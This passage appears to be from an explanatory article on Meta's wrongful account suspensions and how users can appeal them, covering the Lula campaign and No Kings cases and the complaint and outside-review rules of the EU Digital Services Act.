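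During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent. Meta denied this and blamed technical errors. The electoral court ordered equal treatment and threatened a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Wallace reports that Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Reviewing restrictions this quickly is much cheaper for two campaigns than for millions of users, but the promise shows that Meta can provide quick human review when a mistake would be expensive enough.

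The same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting, then said the next day that its security systems had wrongly reacted to an AI tool reading large numbers of profiles and posts. If so, the error came from a system that monitors traffic, not from a language model that misread a post. The Oversight Board said that Meta's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts extra review, should have covered No Kings and would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). Covering prominent accounts in this way would not help ordinary users such as a teacher or a printer.

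### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta, like all but the smallest platforms, to offer users a free complaints system for at least six months after it removes their content or suspends their account. Meta must handle complaints promptly and not arbitrarily, and reverse a decision when the complaint shows it was unfounded. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and Meta may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

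The word "solely" is loose enough that a company may comply by having a reviewer approve 500 of a model's refusals in a day, although such a review adds little. Without records of how often reviewers disagree with the model, a regulator would struggle to tell real supervision from a formality.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes, which is a long time for a business whose customers mainly contact it through the banned account. Users can still go to court.

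Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. A user who loses doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. A wrongful refusal that saved the platform $4 on human review could therefore cost it much more. This incentive works only if users know about the option, so Article 20 requires platforms to mention it when they decide a complaint.

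The Hansons ran their business from Portugal, so these rules should have covered them. Meta told them they could not request another review. Unless the rest of the notice mentioned outside bodies, that message was at best incomplete. Ault was in Canada and had no right to either procedure under EU law.

| Issue | Oversight Board's principles | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a ban | Name the rule and the penalty | Give the facts and the legal or contractual grounds (Article 17) |
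| Automation | Disclose its role | Disclose its use in the decision (Article 17) |
| Human review | Prioritise it in edge cases | No complaint decided solely by automated means (Article 20) |
| Outside review | Not among the principles | Certified bodies, without binding power (Article 21) |
| Legal force | None | Binding in the EU, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The Board asks for less human review than EU law already requires, so its principles matter most outside the EU, where many of the complaining users live.

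The act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. A high reversal rate at an outside body wouldn't mean that most bans are wrong, because people who go to one have already lost an appeal and still think they are right. The rate could also be misleadingly low, since a banned user may no longer be able to see or download the disputed posts, and the body then depends on the platform for evidence.
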